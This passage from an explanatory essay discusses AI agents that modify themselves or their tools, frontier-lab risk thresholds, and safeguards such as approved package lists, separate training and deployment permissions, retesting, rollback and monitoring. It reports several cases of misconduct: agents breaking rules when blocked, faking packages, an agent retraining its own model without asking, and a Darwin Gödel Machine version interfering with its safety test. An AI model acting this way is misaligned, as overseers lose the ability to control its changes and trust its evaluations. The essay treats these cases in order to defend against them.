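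Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been at version 3.3 since May 2026. Its threshold for AI research is reached when the pace of progress doubles, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified that it refers to progress in overall AI capabilities. The difference is large, since Cotra's rough calculation suggests that doubling the pace could require researchers to work ten times as fast.

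In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to either observed or expected acceleration.

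Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had levels for accelerating and automating AI research in its September 2025 version.

An agent could install a malicious package or save a script that leaks passwords without coming near any of these thresholds. The agent that retrained its own model in Irregular's experiment was only trying to fix a translation program. There is a reasonable case for leaving out such incidents, because the frameworks are about severe harm and a company can't convene its safety committee every time an agent installs a library. But a model just below a threshold for hacking might exceed it with software it finds itself, so a company that ignores tools could misjudge the risks its framework does cover.

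### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection against bad packages is a list of approved ones. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to scan all incoming packages and allow only approved software on its employees' computers. A list like this blocks made-up package names, since nobody would have approved them. It doesn't cover scripts the agent writes itself, and it can leave an agent without a program it needs.

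Agents have most often broken rules when a task was blocked. An approved list should therefore come with an easy way to request an addition or report that the job can't continue. In Matter's experiments, combining a clear rule with a clear way to stop prevented faked packages.

Keeping each package at a fixed version protects against a different attack, in which someone adds malicious code to a later release of a trusted program. The agent keeps installing the exact version that somebody checked. But it also misses security patches until a person approves the newer version, so fixed versions need regular maintenance.

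The most useful step for changes to a model is to separate permission to train from permission to deploy the result. Irregular's agent had both. With only permission to train, it could still have trained a candidate and measured whether it fixed the translations, but a person would have decided whether to deploy it. Anthropic's 2024 plans similarly required more than one person to authorise access to model weights, and limited how long that access lasted. Such approvals add little work where retraining is rare.

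Retesting an agent after every lasting change would address the central problem most directly, but it is expensive. Testing one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $350. At that price, testing each of the 1,085 changes the agent Hope made to itself would have cost about $380,000, more than three times the cost of Hope's model use over the same period.

Skipping the tests is risky even if nearly every change is safe. If each change independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a safety behaviour, the chance of at least one break in 1,085 changes would be

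1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁸⁵ ≈ 66%.

A sensible compromise is to match the test to the change. A new skill might get a quick review of its text and a few trial tasks, while new weights would get the full set of safety tests. The testers should also read the skill library, because an unsafe skill may not load during the test. The agent shouldn't be able to interfere with the test, which one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

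If a test fails, restoring an earlier version may not be enough. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it build up memories from users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On a scale of decisiveness, the agent had scored 2.0 at first and 7.0 after the change. It now scored 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

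(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment used only five tasks, and another model did the scoring. It also didn't test an agent that kept its careful description while serving the same users, and the memories might have made that agent more decisive too. Operators should still save the instructions, memory, skills and weights together, and restore them together.

Containment and monitoring are the main protection against unapproved changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring when staff use them internally, and further protections after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. eWeek reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while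 it strengthened its safeguards.

One objection to strict limits is that they make agents much less useful. People use coding agents partly because the agents can install what a project needs without asking. An agent that could never load a new skill would also lose the large gains that human-written skills produced in SkillsBench. Users may also switch the limits off if they find them too annoying.

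Mao and colleagues measured this trade-off with OpenClaw and two methods of learning skills. Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, uses a model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and delete them, and retires skills that later lead to harm. A gentler version keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of ordinary tasks. They compared both versions with SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules, and with a system that judges skills only by their usefulness.

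| Safeguard | New tasks where the agent loaded an unsafe skill | New tasks with harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Judging skills by usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, gentler version | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The share of tasks completed fell by 12.7 percentage points with SafeEvolve, which supports the objection. The gentler version lost only 1.3 points, and SecureClaw prevented about as much harm while completing more tasks than the unprotected agent. Managing skills for usefulness alone prevented more than half of the harm and gave the best performance. Each rate covers 150 tasks, so the differences in harm between the last three rows are only one or two tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent loaded far fewer unsafe skills, which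 might matter more over a longer period.

A better reply to the objection is that limits can depend on how long a change lasts, with approval needed only for changes that outlast the job. An agent could install almost anything in a temporary environment that contains no passwords and that the operator deletes after the job. For the 500 recordings, it would install Whisper, produce the transcripts and lose the program at the end. Reinstalling it the next time would take a few minutes.

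This works less well for an assistant that people value mainly because it adapts to them over months. Hope saved nearly seven changes to itself per day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take a person more than an hour every day, which a company might accept but most people with a personal assistant would not.
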